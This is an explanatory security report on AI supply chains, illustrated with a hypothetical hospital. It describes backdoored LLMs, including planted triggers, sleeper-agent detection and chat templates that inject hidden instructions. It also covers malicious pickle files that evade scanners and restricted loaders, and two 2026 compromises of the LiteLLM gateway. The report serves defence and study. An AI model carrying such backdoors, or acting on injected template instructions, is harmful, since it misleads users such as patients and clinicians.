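An organisation that has only the weights can still search them for signs of a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results for a Microsoft scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, which does not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger in most of six models poisoned to write insecure code, a more varied behaviour. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

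That is a strong result for a problem that looked nearly hopeless a few years ago, but 13 clean models are too few to establish the false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still make no errors on 13 of them about half the time. If one in 1,000 published models had a backdoor, such a scanner would raise about 50 false alarms for every backdoor it found. The method also works best on fixed triggers, and an attacker who knows about it could train the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

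Other methods give an investigator clues rather than a definite answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a version of Llama 2 that responds to a fixed marker built around the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them triggered the behaviour, but they could help an investigator guess what to try next.

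A backdoor is easier to recognise when it is triggered. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with triggers from ordinary ones almost perfectly by measuring the internal activity of models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The researchers had planted the triggers and knew what they were, which a real defender would not. They also found that the internal features that best recognised a trigger did not always control the model's behaviour, so switching them off may not disable the backdoor. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) presents a method that compares replies with a safe baseline and asks control questions with known answers, without access to the model's internals. The paper reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms. The method can warn only after the model has written a suspicious reply, which is too late if another program has already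 acted on it.

Nobody appears to have run any of these tools on a model as large as Saint-Luc's. A hospital could still reasonably scan its model's weights and investigate any alarm, but a scan that raised no alarm would be only weak evidence that the model had not been poisoned.

### Limiting what a backdoor can do

Since no check on the data or the weights is reliable, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the agent does. Whatever the trigger, their backdoor has to run a command and reach the attacker's server. An outbound allow list would block the download. Requiring a person to approve any command that fetches and runs a program would stop the attack one step earlier. Either measure would have worked against every version of their attack, even if nobody knew the model was poisoned.

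This protection works only if the planted behaviour is an action. Saint-Luc's assistant only writes text, so a backdoor might make it leave an allergy out of the summary whenever a certain drug name appears, and no firewall would detect it. The program suggested earlier for poisoned letters would catch that omission too, because it checks summaries against the patient's record regardless of how an error arose.

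## Malicious model files and what a signature proves

A malicious model file can run an attacker's program while the server loads it, whereas a backdoor in the model's weights does nothing until the model answers prompts. Organisations usually get open models from public repositories. Hugging Face, the largest, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, and anyone with an account can add another.

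Suppose Saint-Luc wanted to replace its Qwen3 model with a version that a stranger had trained further on French medical letters. The repository would contain the weights, and probably settings files, a template for formatting conversations and some Python code. An attacker could use any of these.

### Why loading a pickle file can run a program

Many developers save their models with pickle, a Python module that can store almost any Python object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. Some of these instructions import a Python function and call it, as Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025). Such calls rebuild the tables of weights in a harmless model, but an attacker can use them to run commands on the computer with all the access of whoever loaded the file. The commands run as the file loads,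 so a hospital that tests the model's medical answers afterwards is too late to prevent the attack.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, removes this risk because it has no instruction for calling a function. A safetensors file holds the weights and a short description of how to arrange them, and loading it just copies numbers into memory.

Developers have been slow to give up pickle. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% still contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only in that format. Alibaba released Qwen3 as safetensors, but people who adapt such models sometimes add a pickle file, for example to record their training settings. Saint-Luc's invented download could therefore contain one even though the original did not.

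### Scanners and restricted loaders

People who have to use pickle have two main defences. A scanner looks for functions on a forbidden list and warns the user if it finds any. A restricted loader calls only functions on a permitted list and stops at anything else. PyTorch, the software behind most open models, has used its restricted loader by default since version 2.6.

Kellas and colleagues tested both kinds on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for research, and 252 harmless ones. They also tested PickleBall, their own loader, which works out a separate list of permitted functions for each software library.

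| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed | Harmless models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scans the file without loading it | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it does | 47.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One list of permitted functions | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | A list for each library | 0% | 20.2% |

ModelTracer missed so many because it monitored only a few kinds of activity, such as starting a program or opening a network connection, and did not detect malicious models that read or wrote files. Most of the malicious models that ModelScan missed used functions that weren't on its list. Nobody can list every dangerous function in every Python library, so a longer list helps only until an attacker finds a function missing from it.

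The restricted loaders did better but rejected many good models. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, about 15% had a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. Some software libraries respond by switching that loader off, which leaves their users with only scanners.

The 0% miss rates were also measured on attacks that nobody had designed to beat these loaders. In *ShadowPickle* (July 2026), Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun reported an attack that evaded detection 63% of the time across ten scanners and also got past PyTorch's restricted loader. They believed it was the first to do so, but *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, April 2026) had already described a different way past the same loader. A restricted loader is still worth using because it blocks the common attacks, but a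 hospital shouldn't load a stranger's pickle file on a working server just because the loader is on.

The number of malicious models in circulation is hard to estimate. Pradhan and colleagues cite one search that found 91 among about 760,000 models on Hugging Face, or about one in 8,400, and another that found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The second search used ModelTracer, which missed nearly half the malicious models in the PickleBall test, so 14 is probably too low. Neither rate is the chance that a given download is malicious, because attackers will try to make their models popular.

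### What a safe format leaves open

Safetensors stores whatever weights it is given, including weights that contain a backdoor learned from poisoned data or that someone has deliberately edited. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers edited an open model to give a false answer on one subject and uploaded it under a name that closely resembled the original developer's.

A settings file can be dangerous even though it contains only names and values, because the program that reads it may act on those values. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes such a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. A malicious settings file could make the library download code from an attacker's repository and run it with all the user's privileges. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, the attack bypassed the library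 setting meant to forbid code from a repository. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT EXDIR 101* warns of a similar danger in Hydra, a tool that some AI libraries use to build objects from settings, and notes that it can affect models stored as safetensors.

The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the text format a model expects. It runs on every request and can add its own text. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered the templates of 18 models and left the weights untouched. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added hidden instructions to the prompt, and the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The team measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans,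 and a filter on users' messages would not help either, because the hidden instructions are not in the message.

This attack is easiest with GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the template into one file. Developers usually release full-size weights, and volunteers then make the compressed GGUF versions that many people run. Any of these volunteers could change the template, and few users would think to check it.

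Some models also come with Python code because their design is too unusual for a settings file to describe. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7% of the total. Once a user agrees to trust this code, it runs with the user's full privileges. The team ran four scanners that Hugging Face's checks draw on, and none flagged any code that runs during loading. The code may have been clean, but these scanners mainly examine the model files, so the lack of warnings is almost no evidence that the accompanying code is safe.

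### A copy of an OpenAI release

In May 2026 an attacker used accompanying code against real users through a Hugging Face repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release and copied its description almost word for word. The repository included a loading script that downloaded a program for stealing information from Windows computers, according to the security company HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). HiddenLayer identified the malicious code on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed the repository.

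By then the repository was among the top trending on the site, with 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, says these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated", so the number of victims is unknown. The inflated count was probably part of the attack, because many people take high downloads as a sign that a model is safe.

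The attacker got in by persuading people to run a script from a stranger's account. A safe weight format would have made no difference, because the malicious code was in a separate file. Either checking the account name against OpenAI's or running the script first on an isolated machine would have stopped the attack.

### How model signing works

People are bad at checking names, and a familiar account can still distribute a bad file if someone breaks into it. Model signing replaces a glance at the name with a cryptographic check. The main standard is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues introduced in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). OpenSSF is an industry foundation for the security of open-source software. With the public log that many signers use, the process has five steps:

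1. The developer's signing program computes a hash of every file in the release.
2. It writes the name and hash of each file into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
4. It records the signature in a public log, where nobody can change or delete an entry unnoticed.
5. Before loading the model, the user checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

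Signing a manifest of file hashes lets one signature cover the weights, settings, template and code. If someone changes a single weight, the file no longer matches its hash in the manifest, and correcting the manifest invalidates the signature. The check should also fail when it finds a file that isn't in the manifest, because otherwise an attacker could add one. Hashing takes little time, about eight minutes for the 470 GB of Qwen3-235B at one gigabyte a second.

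Signing keys are hard to manage because a developer has to guard a private key for years and users have to find the right public key. Sigstore, a free signing service, offers keyless signing as an alternative. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a new key. The certificate expires within minutes, and the signer discards the private key after signing. Sigstore's public log shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Developers can also search the log for signatures that someone else has made in their name.

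*Sentry* (2025) describes three layers in a Sigstore bundle, the file that holds the signature. The innermost layer is the signed statement, the middle layer is an envelope that adds the signature, and the outer layer contains the certificate or public key needed to check it.

The user still has to supply the identity to check against. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command for verifying a model requires the signer's claimed identity and the login service that confirms it. Without these, the check is nearly useless, because anyone can sign a file as themselves. The creator of the fake Privacy Filter could have produced a valid signature, but not one from OpenAI's account.

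### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or identity approved exactly these bytes, and that the bytes haven't changed since. If the signature is recorded in a public log, the log also shows roughly when the bytes were signed.

A signature doesn't show that the content was safe when the signer approved it. A developer can unknowingly sign a poisoned or tampered model, and someone who steals the signer's password can sign one deliberately. At least one malicious release in 2026 carried a valid signature.

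A signature doesn't show who made the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses a signed version of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed, as its example. Users verify it with NVIDIA's certificate, which shows that NVIDIA approved this copy, but they still have to trust that NVIDIA got it from Meta unaltered. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users also download the certificate from the same online service as the model, so a careful hospital would obtain it separately, as it would a public key for an isolated network.

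A signature is still useful after an attack. Google (2023) argues that a model altered in an attack like PoisonGPT would either fail the signature check or be traceable to whoever signed it. Tracing the signer helps less if the attacker used a throwaway account.

### Build provenance and bills of materials

A developer's signature also does not cover modified versions of its model. In the invented Saint-Luc example, even if Alibaba had signed Qwen3, its signature would not match the version the hospital downloaded, because further training changes the weights. Compressing a model changes them too. The hospital would have only the stranger's signature and the stranger's word that the model started out as Qwen3.

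SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for recording how someone produced a file. The record, called build provenance, can list the original model, the training data and the program that combined them, with a hash of each. At the higher levels, the system that did the work signs the record, so a developer can't easily edit it. With such a record for the French medical model, the hospital could confirm that the training started from Alibaba's published weights, but it would still have to decide whether to trust the medical letters. Ordinary software projects have used SLSA for some years, but Fogel and colleagues find nothing comparable that protects the templates in open models.

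An AI bill of materials lists a system's components, such as its base model, datasets and software libraries. It is mainly useful after someone discovers a flaw. When the Transformers flaw became public, a hospital with such lists could have searched them for versions older than 5.3.0 instead of inspecting every server.

The two main formats for these lists are CycloneDX and SPDX. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif objects that both record a model's history without cryptographic proof. Developers can partly fix this by including the list among the files they sign, which would reveal any later change. A signed list can still be inaccurate if whoever wrote it was careless or dishonest. Google (2025) plans to extend signing to datasets and then to tamper-proof records that programs can read, which would let investigators trace a bad ingredient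 automatically.

### How many developers sign

The tools are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software on 4 April 2025. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025 and marks them with a badge.

Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, has tried a more convenient approach. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which the site signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. Developers don't have to do anything, but someone who steals an account can also upload models signed under its owner's identity. OpenSSF calls the work both an integration and an experiment, and "experiment" seems more accurate.

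This is limited uptake for a practice that OpenSSF calls an industry standard. OpenSSF's examples of hubs that have adopted signing include NVIDIA's catalogue and Kaggle, but not Hugging Face, which hosts most open models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared registries for ordinary packages, containers and models, and found that requiring signatures increased their number, while good signing tools improved their quality. Tools for signing models now exist, but most hubs don't require signatures. A requirement might increase uptake, but for now a hospital will often find no signature to check.

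### An attack split between two files

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies what happens when a signature covers only part of a release. The attack uses two files outside the model. One is the wrapper, a program that builds the prompt and formats the finished reply, and the other is a settings file that the wrapper reads.

The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the settings file contains codes that look like ordinary checksums. If both are present and match, the wrapper alters the model's reply after the model has written it. Otherwise, the user gets the normal reply. Each file is harmless alone, although the wrapper contains the dormant code that makes the change. In the main experiments, the change was only a visible banner, but an attacker could use the same method to reorder recommendations or reword a warning.

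The team tested 15 models, including some that companies offer only over the internet. These are the results for the five newest, as the share of replies in which the change still got through:

| Model | No defence | Settings check | Wrapper scan | PromptShield | Partial signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 91% | 74% | 72% | 69% | 76% |
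| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 77% | 75% | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 100% | 76% | 74% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94% | 80% | 78% | 76% | 82% |

PromptShield is a filter for suspicious prompts and replies. Partial signing covers items such as the weights but not the wrapper or settings. On the other ten models, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without a defence and 66% to 81% with one. Ordinary quality tests would probably miss the attack, because the models' scores changed by less than two percentage points on six of the seven test sets.

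The table is weak evidence of how much each defence helps, because its figures are hard to believe as measurements. A signature on the weights can't affect a banner that the wrapper adds later, yet the attack's success rate with Llama-3.2-3B falls from 98% to 75% when the signature is checked. Arif and colleagues attribute results below 100% to formatting, parsing and filtering, but checking a signature does none of these. The gaps between the defences are also almost the same for every model. The wrapper scan is exactly two points below the settings check in all five rows, which would be a strange coincidence in separate experiments.

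The argument about signing doesn't depend on these numbers. Signing only the weights doesn't stop the attack because the attacker leaves them unchanged, so the signature remains valid and the server loads the model as usual. If the signature covers the whole bundle, changing the wrapper or the settings file changes a hash and the check fails. Arif and colleagues infer from this design that it blocks the attack, but they did not test it.

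The paper's argument holds only if an honest party signed a clean bundle and the user checks that the signature is from that party. In the paper's main scenario, the attacker uploads a modified copy of a whole release and could also sign it. The attack also needs a secret key in the settings of the computer that runs the wrapper. An outsider would have to put the key there another way, so the attack is more practical for an insider or a dishonest contractor.

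A hospital can't rely on the model developer to sign everything, because the hospital writes much of the wrapper itself. At Saint-Luc, the wrapper is the coordinating software that builds each prompt, which Alibaba has never seen. The hospital could sign its own assembled system after testing it. The paper proposes a similar check during use that compares the live wrapper with a trusted hash and records the result for each reply. In the paper's tests, this check stopped the attack and added less than 0.5% to the response time. It would not help if the trusted copy was already malicious.

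### A quarantine zone for imported models

A signature can't show that a model is safe, so the hospital needs somewhere to examine the model. NSA and its partners call such a place a secure development zone. Chang and colleagues list several of the necessary measures, including model scanning, provenance tracking and network segmentation. The design below puts these measures in a practical order.

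The zone is a separate part of the network with no patient data, no real passwords and no route to the working servers. One machine is allowed to connect to the repository and nowhere else. It downloads files but never loads them, and it should request an exact version because a repository's owner can later put different files under the same name.

Staff run the quick checks next. They verify the signature, if there is one, against the identity they expect, compare the files with the developer's list, and reject any pickle file that has a safetensors equivalent. If the model exists only as pickle, staff can load it in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection and save the weights as safetensors. They then destroy the virtual machine and keep only the new weight file. The developer's signature won't match the converted file, so staff record the hashes of both versions.

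Unlike the weights, settings, templates and code are short enough for a person to read. For the French medical model, a reviewer would compare the chat template with Alibaba's and ask for an explanation of every difference. In the study by Fogel and colleagues, the malicious change took fewer than ten lines, which are easy to miss in a template of several hundred lines but obvious in a line-by-line comparison. Fogel and colleagues also found only 3,130 different templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026. Most models evidently reuse a common template, so a hospital could keep the hashes of those it has reviewed and read only new ones.

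The model then runs in another disposable virtual machine, which has no outside connection but contains a few decoy passwords. Monitoring software outside the machine records every program the model's code starts, every file it opens and every connection it attempts. ModelTracer missed attacks because it ignored file access. A model has no good reason to read a password file or contact an unknown server, so either would be enough to reject it. The test machine should have the same software versions as the working server, since a settings file that does nothing in one version of a library may run code in another.

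This test can miss an attack. Malicious code can check whether it is in a virtual machine, or wait a week before acting. The fake Privacy Filter fetched malware for Windows, so a test on a Linux server might have revealed little about what the script would do on staff's Windows laptops. Reading the code would have been more reliable in that case.

If the model passes, it moves on to the hospital's medical tests. Two people then approve the complete bundle and sign it with the hospital's own key, and the working servers will not load anything without that signature. The key must stay outside the quarantine zone, or malicious code there could approve itself. A backdoor in the weights could still pass all of these checks, so the working servers need the same limits on outgoing connections as they would for an uninspected model.

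## Two compromises of the LiteLLM gateway in 2026

Attackers compromised LiteLLM, the gateway software that Saint-Luc uses, twice in 2026. In March, attackers stole a publishing token and uploaded malicious packages without going through the project's release pipeline. In October, an attacker took over the pipeline, which built and signed a malicious version as it would any other. That version, 1.107.0, was released on 21 October with a valid signature.

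Programs use LiteLLM to send requests to more than 100 language models in one common format, according to its documentation. A developer can build it into a single application or, as Saint-Luc did, run it as a gateway. The gateway keeps the keys to an organisation's model accounts in its database, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users. Anyone who steals those keys can run models at the organisation's expense. The machine running the gateway may also hold passwords for databases and cloud services.

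LiteLLM is also installed 15 to 20 million times in a typical week, according to PyPI's incident report (2026) on the March attack, so even a short-lived malicious version can reach many machines.

### A compromised scanner in the build system

The March attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner for known software flaws. Aqua had replaced its credentials after an earlier breach, but it missed some, and the attackers got back in. On 19 March they released a malicious version of Trivy and changed the version labels in one of Trivy's code repositories to point to the malicious version, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

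LiteLLM's build system, the machines that test and package its code, ran Trivy as a security check. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the script that installed Trivy always fetched the newest version and never checked it against a known hash. On 24 March the build system therefore ran a malicious version of Trivy, which stole the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.

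PyPI also traces the stolen token to Trivy, but BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* could not confirm which machine or session leaked it and does not rule out that it was stolen another way.

Pinning Trivy to a specific version would have kept the malicious one out. The build system also gave the scanner access to the publishing token, which it didn't need to scan code. If the scan had run separately from the publishing step, even a malicious scanner would have had no token to steal.

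The attackers used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. Neither had a matching release in LiteLLM's public code repository, so comparing PyPI with the repository would have exposed them. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware in them collected passwords, cloud credentials and login keys, and sent them to a web address that imitated the project's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a startup file, which Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM.

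### How many people installed the March versions

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's maintainers say about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when it blocked further downloads. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, by Comet, a company that had to check its own systems, gives about four hours. The maintainers and PyPI had the most direct evidence, so their accounts deserve more weight than Comet's.

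PyPI's duration also fits the number of downloads better than the maintainers' does. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce about 68,000 downloads, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 of the malicious versions. Over 152 minutes, the expected total is

152 × 1,700 ≈ 258,000

and 119,000 is about 46% of that. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest. The rest had presumably pinned a version, which means that they named the exact one they wanted.

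Pinning also protected users of the official LiteLLM container image, because its build used fixed versions of its components. Others installed LiteLLM only because another package they used depended on it. Comet had to read the installation logs of more than 50 code repositories to learn which version each had fetched.

The attack might have lasted longer if the malware had worked better. A bug in it crashed machines, which is how people noticed it.

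Few organisations have confirmed that the attack harmed them. Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI companies, acknowledged that it was affected. Attackers also published malicious versions of the communications company Telnyx's package on PyPI. PyPI attributes this to the Trivy compromise, so Telnyx was a victim of the same campaign but not necessarily of the LiteLLM compromise.

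The largest estimate, from the security company CloudSEK, put the exposure at 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that CloudSEK reconstructed these figures and that they need independent checking. The companies it names, including Nvidia and Samsung, are only potential victims. The number of pipelines is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads, so most of them can't have fetched the package directly from PyPI.

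Investigators later linked the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two men they allege are members.

### What the maintainers changed in the spring

The maintainers stopped all releases, replaced their credentials and brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. They compared earlier packages with the public source code and found no tampering. On 30 March they released version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline that used isolated build environments and kept releases separate from other work. They also began signing their container images. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* describes a new working group to write threat models and audit the build process.

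The project also adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces the stored publishing token with a short-lived one that PyPI gives to an approved pipeline each time it publishes. This deals directly with the March attack, because there is no longer a long-lived token to steal.

Pipeline-only publishing stops a compromised developer account from publishing a malicious package only if the account can't control the pipeline. At LiteLLM, one account could control it. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing product, overstates the protection when it says that a compromised developer account "cannot be used to publish a malicious package".

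### From a forgotten key to an official release

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the maintainers' final account of the October attack. It replaces their earlier updates, some of which were wrong. News reports from the first two days repeat some of those errors.

On 27 May, a settings file appeared in one of LiteLLM's public code repositories. It contained the master key to the company's own installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that lets AI agents propose changes to code. Staff quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the file and identified the keys that needed revoking, but did not revoke the master key.

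On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it to enter the platform. The platform held a GitHub access token so that its agents could submit proposals. This token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave the attacker full control of every repository. GitHub issues such tokens after a user completes a two-step login, so the attacker did not have to complete one.

The attacker then added code to internal repositories, which made the build system reveal its stored secrets. Those secrets included tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights and credentials for several internal systems. On those systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to model accounts.

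The attacker next targeted the repository that controls releases. They proposed a change that would make it take the package from a malicious source, but couldn't get the necessary approval, so they used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and made the change. Finally, they triggered a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another, and the official pipeline carried it out.

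| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | The malicious package appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The malicious container images appear |
| Shortly before 13:00 | The maintainers discover the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI stops offering the package |
| 14:20 | The maintainers remove the container images |

The images stayed up almost an hour longer than the package because it was early morning in California, and the maintainers had to wake the people with access to the image registry. An emergency plan should give somebody on duty the power to withdraw a release, even if that person can't publish one.

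The malware again ran whenever Python started. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it stole cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and the model keys in the gateway's database, and gave the attacker a way back into the machine. This time the official container image offered no protection, because the labels "latest" and "main-stable", which many operators use to get the current version, both pointed to malicious images.

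Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could use. When Martin wrote on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach and nobody had publicly identified the attacker.

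Downloads averaged about 470 a minute in October, compared with about 780 in March. More users may have pinned their versions after the first attack, but the comparison is weak because the two counts come from different organisations and the attacks happened at different times of day.

### Why two approvals did not mean two people

LiteLLM's pipeline could check only that two accounts had agreed to a release, and one attacker controlled both.

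Normally, an authorised engineer would start a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. A remote attacker who had copied a token would still have needed that device, which was kept in a locked office. Earlier that week, however, the maintainers had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, because they wanted to publish more often for a while and add fixes to older versions.

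Jensen and Wang say the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the device requirement anyway. They are probably right, since the attacker had already used that token to disable the restrictions on the release repository. They believe the attacker used separate identities to attract less attention in the audit logs.

The relaxed rule still made the attack easier. The device requirement would have forced the attacker to make another conspicuous change to the settings. But nobody noticed the attacker's first change in time, so there is little reason to think a second would have alerted anyone. Alerting every maintainer whenever someone weakens a release rule would have given them a chance to notice both changes.

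A more reliable approach is to keep the final approval where the GitHub owner can't switch it off. PyPI recommends requiring a human review on GitHub before each release, which helps if an engineer's token is stolen, but an owner can change that setting too. If the package repository itself held each release until someone approved it with a hardware key, control of GitHub would not be enough to publish one. The approver would also need to see what the pipeline had built and where the code came from, or they might approve a malicious release that looked routine.

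The same weakness can exist inside a hospital. If two people have to approve each gateway update, but one administrator can edit the list of approvers, that administrator can get an update approved alone. Changes to the list should also need two people, each with a separate device. An account with full permissions may still be necessary for emergencies, but nobody should use it for daily work or give its token to an automated program.

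### Revoking, narrowing and expiring credentials

Revoking the master key in May would have prevented the October attack. Overwriting the file did not secure the key, because anyone could have copied it while it was public. GitHub can also keep an overwritten version available to people who know its address.

The maintainers understood that they had to revoke the exposed keys, but they lacked a check that they had finished. Trying to log in with a key after revoking it takes a minute, and doing so in May would have shown that the master key still worked.

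An expiry date helps when people forget to replace a key. If the master key had been issued on 27 May with a 90-day lifetime, it would have stopped working on 25 August, more than six weeks before the attacker used it.

The agent platform also had far more access than it needed. Its agents only had to propose changes, so it could have used a separate account with permission to do that in a few repositories. An intruder could then have submitted proposals but not disabled the rules for approving them.

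An attacker with even a narrow account could have gained access to more powerful ones, because the build system ran unreviewed code and let it read stored secrets. The attacker got the engineers' tokens this way. Each build job should therefore receive only the secrets it needs, and only after someone has approved the code it runs. In the March attack, a malicious scanner exploited much the same fault.

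The attacker spent 11 days inside LiteLLM's systems before publishing anything, using the owner's token and running new jobs that collected secrets. Both activities are unusual enough to justify an alarm, and an alarm on either could have given the maintainers several days' warning.

### Pinning a version and its hash

An organisation that runs a gateway can't fix the developer's approval process, but it can choose which versions to install. If it had pinned an earlier version, neither malicious release would have reached its servers automatically.

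A version label isn't always enough, because whoever controls a repository may be able to move the label to different code, as the attackers did with Trivy. PyPI therefore recommends a lock file, which lists every package an application needs, with its exact version and hash. The installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. For tools that run in a build system, PyPI recommends using the hash of the source code instead of a label. Container images have hashes too, and an operator who had pinned one would not have received the malicious "main-stable" image in October.

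A hash doesn't help in choosing the next version. Anyone who upgraded to 1.107.0 while it was available and recorded its hash would have pinned the malware. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* suggests installing from a private server that holds only versions staff have examined, which at least makes each upgrade a deliberate decision.

Pinned versions also need updating. After the March attack, the maintainers told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until they could verify later releases. On 29 April they announced an SQL injection flaw in how the gateway checks users' keys. According to LiteLLM's security notices, it affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A hospital that pinned 1.82.6 in March and never updated it would have been free of the malware but would have had a gateway with a publicly known flaw.

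### Waiting before an update, and when not to wait

PyPI also recommends setting the installer to ignore recently published packages, and gives three days as an example waiting period. PyPI removed the malicious packages after 2 hours and 32 minutes in March and 1 hour and 44 minutes in October, so even a one-day wait would have avoided both. The setting applies only to Python packages, so an operator who uses container images needs a separate delay for those. In October the affected images were available for 2 hours and 34 minutes.

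Waiting to install a new release helps only if somebody else finds the malware first. Detection doesn't always depend on early victims, because security researchers regularly scan new PyPI packages without installing them on working systems. But in March the first report took 1 hour and 19 minutes, even though a bug in the malware crashed machines. Quieter malware could go undetected for more than three days, so a waiting period reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

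The more serious objection is that waiting delays security fixes. On 14 October, a week before the malicious release, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) told LiteLLM users to patch immediately. A hospital with a strict three-day rule would have left known flaws open while attackers studied the fix. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents have made this worse, because they can help attackers turn a published fix into a working attack before users have had time to upgrade.

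The solution is to exempt particular fixes from the waiting period. PyPI advises combining the waiting period with a scanner that reports known flaws, and two common updating tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already skip the wait for security updates. If a hypothetical hospital installs 50 gateway updates a year and skips the wait only for the four that fix urgent flaws, the waiting period still covers 92% of its updates.

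The exception should cover one named version and then end. A hospital that responded to the October warning by always installing the newest version could have installed the malicious one a week later. Staff should also confirm that the flaw affects them. If exploiting it requires network access to the gateway, a hospital whose gateway accepts connections only from a few internal servers can wait longer than a company whose gateway is on the internet. Sometimes staff can switch off the vulnerable feature until the waiting period is over.

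An attacker could abuse the exception by presenting malware as an urgent fix, and someone with the owner's token might be able to publish a convincing security notice for it. Even an urgent update should therefore spend an hour or two in a quarantine zone like the one for imported models. In both attacks, an outbound allow list on the working server would have stopped the malware from sending stolen credentials to the attacker's address.

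Removing a bad version is only part of the cleanup. The malware copied every credential it could find, so the maintainers told affected users to replace all the passwords and keys that the machine could reach. This is another reason to limit the keys a gateway holds, since one with keys to only two model accounts is much easier to clean up than one with keys to 50.

### Changes since October

On the day of the attack, the maintainers removed everyone from the GitHub organisation except one account they were sure was safe. They also blocked new releases and began revoking all of the company's credentials, whether or not they had evidence that the attacker had taken them. This was disruptive, but it avoided the mistake they made in May, when they revoked some keys and missed the critical one.

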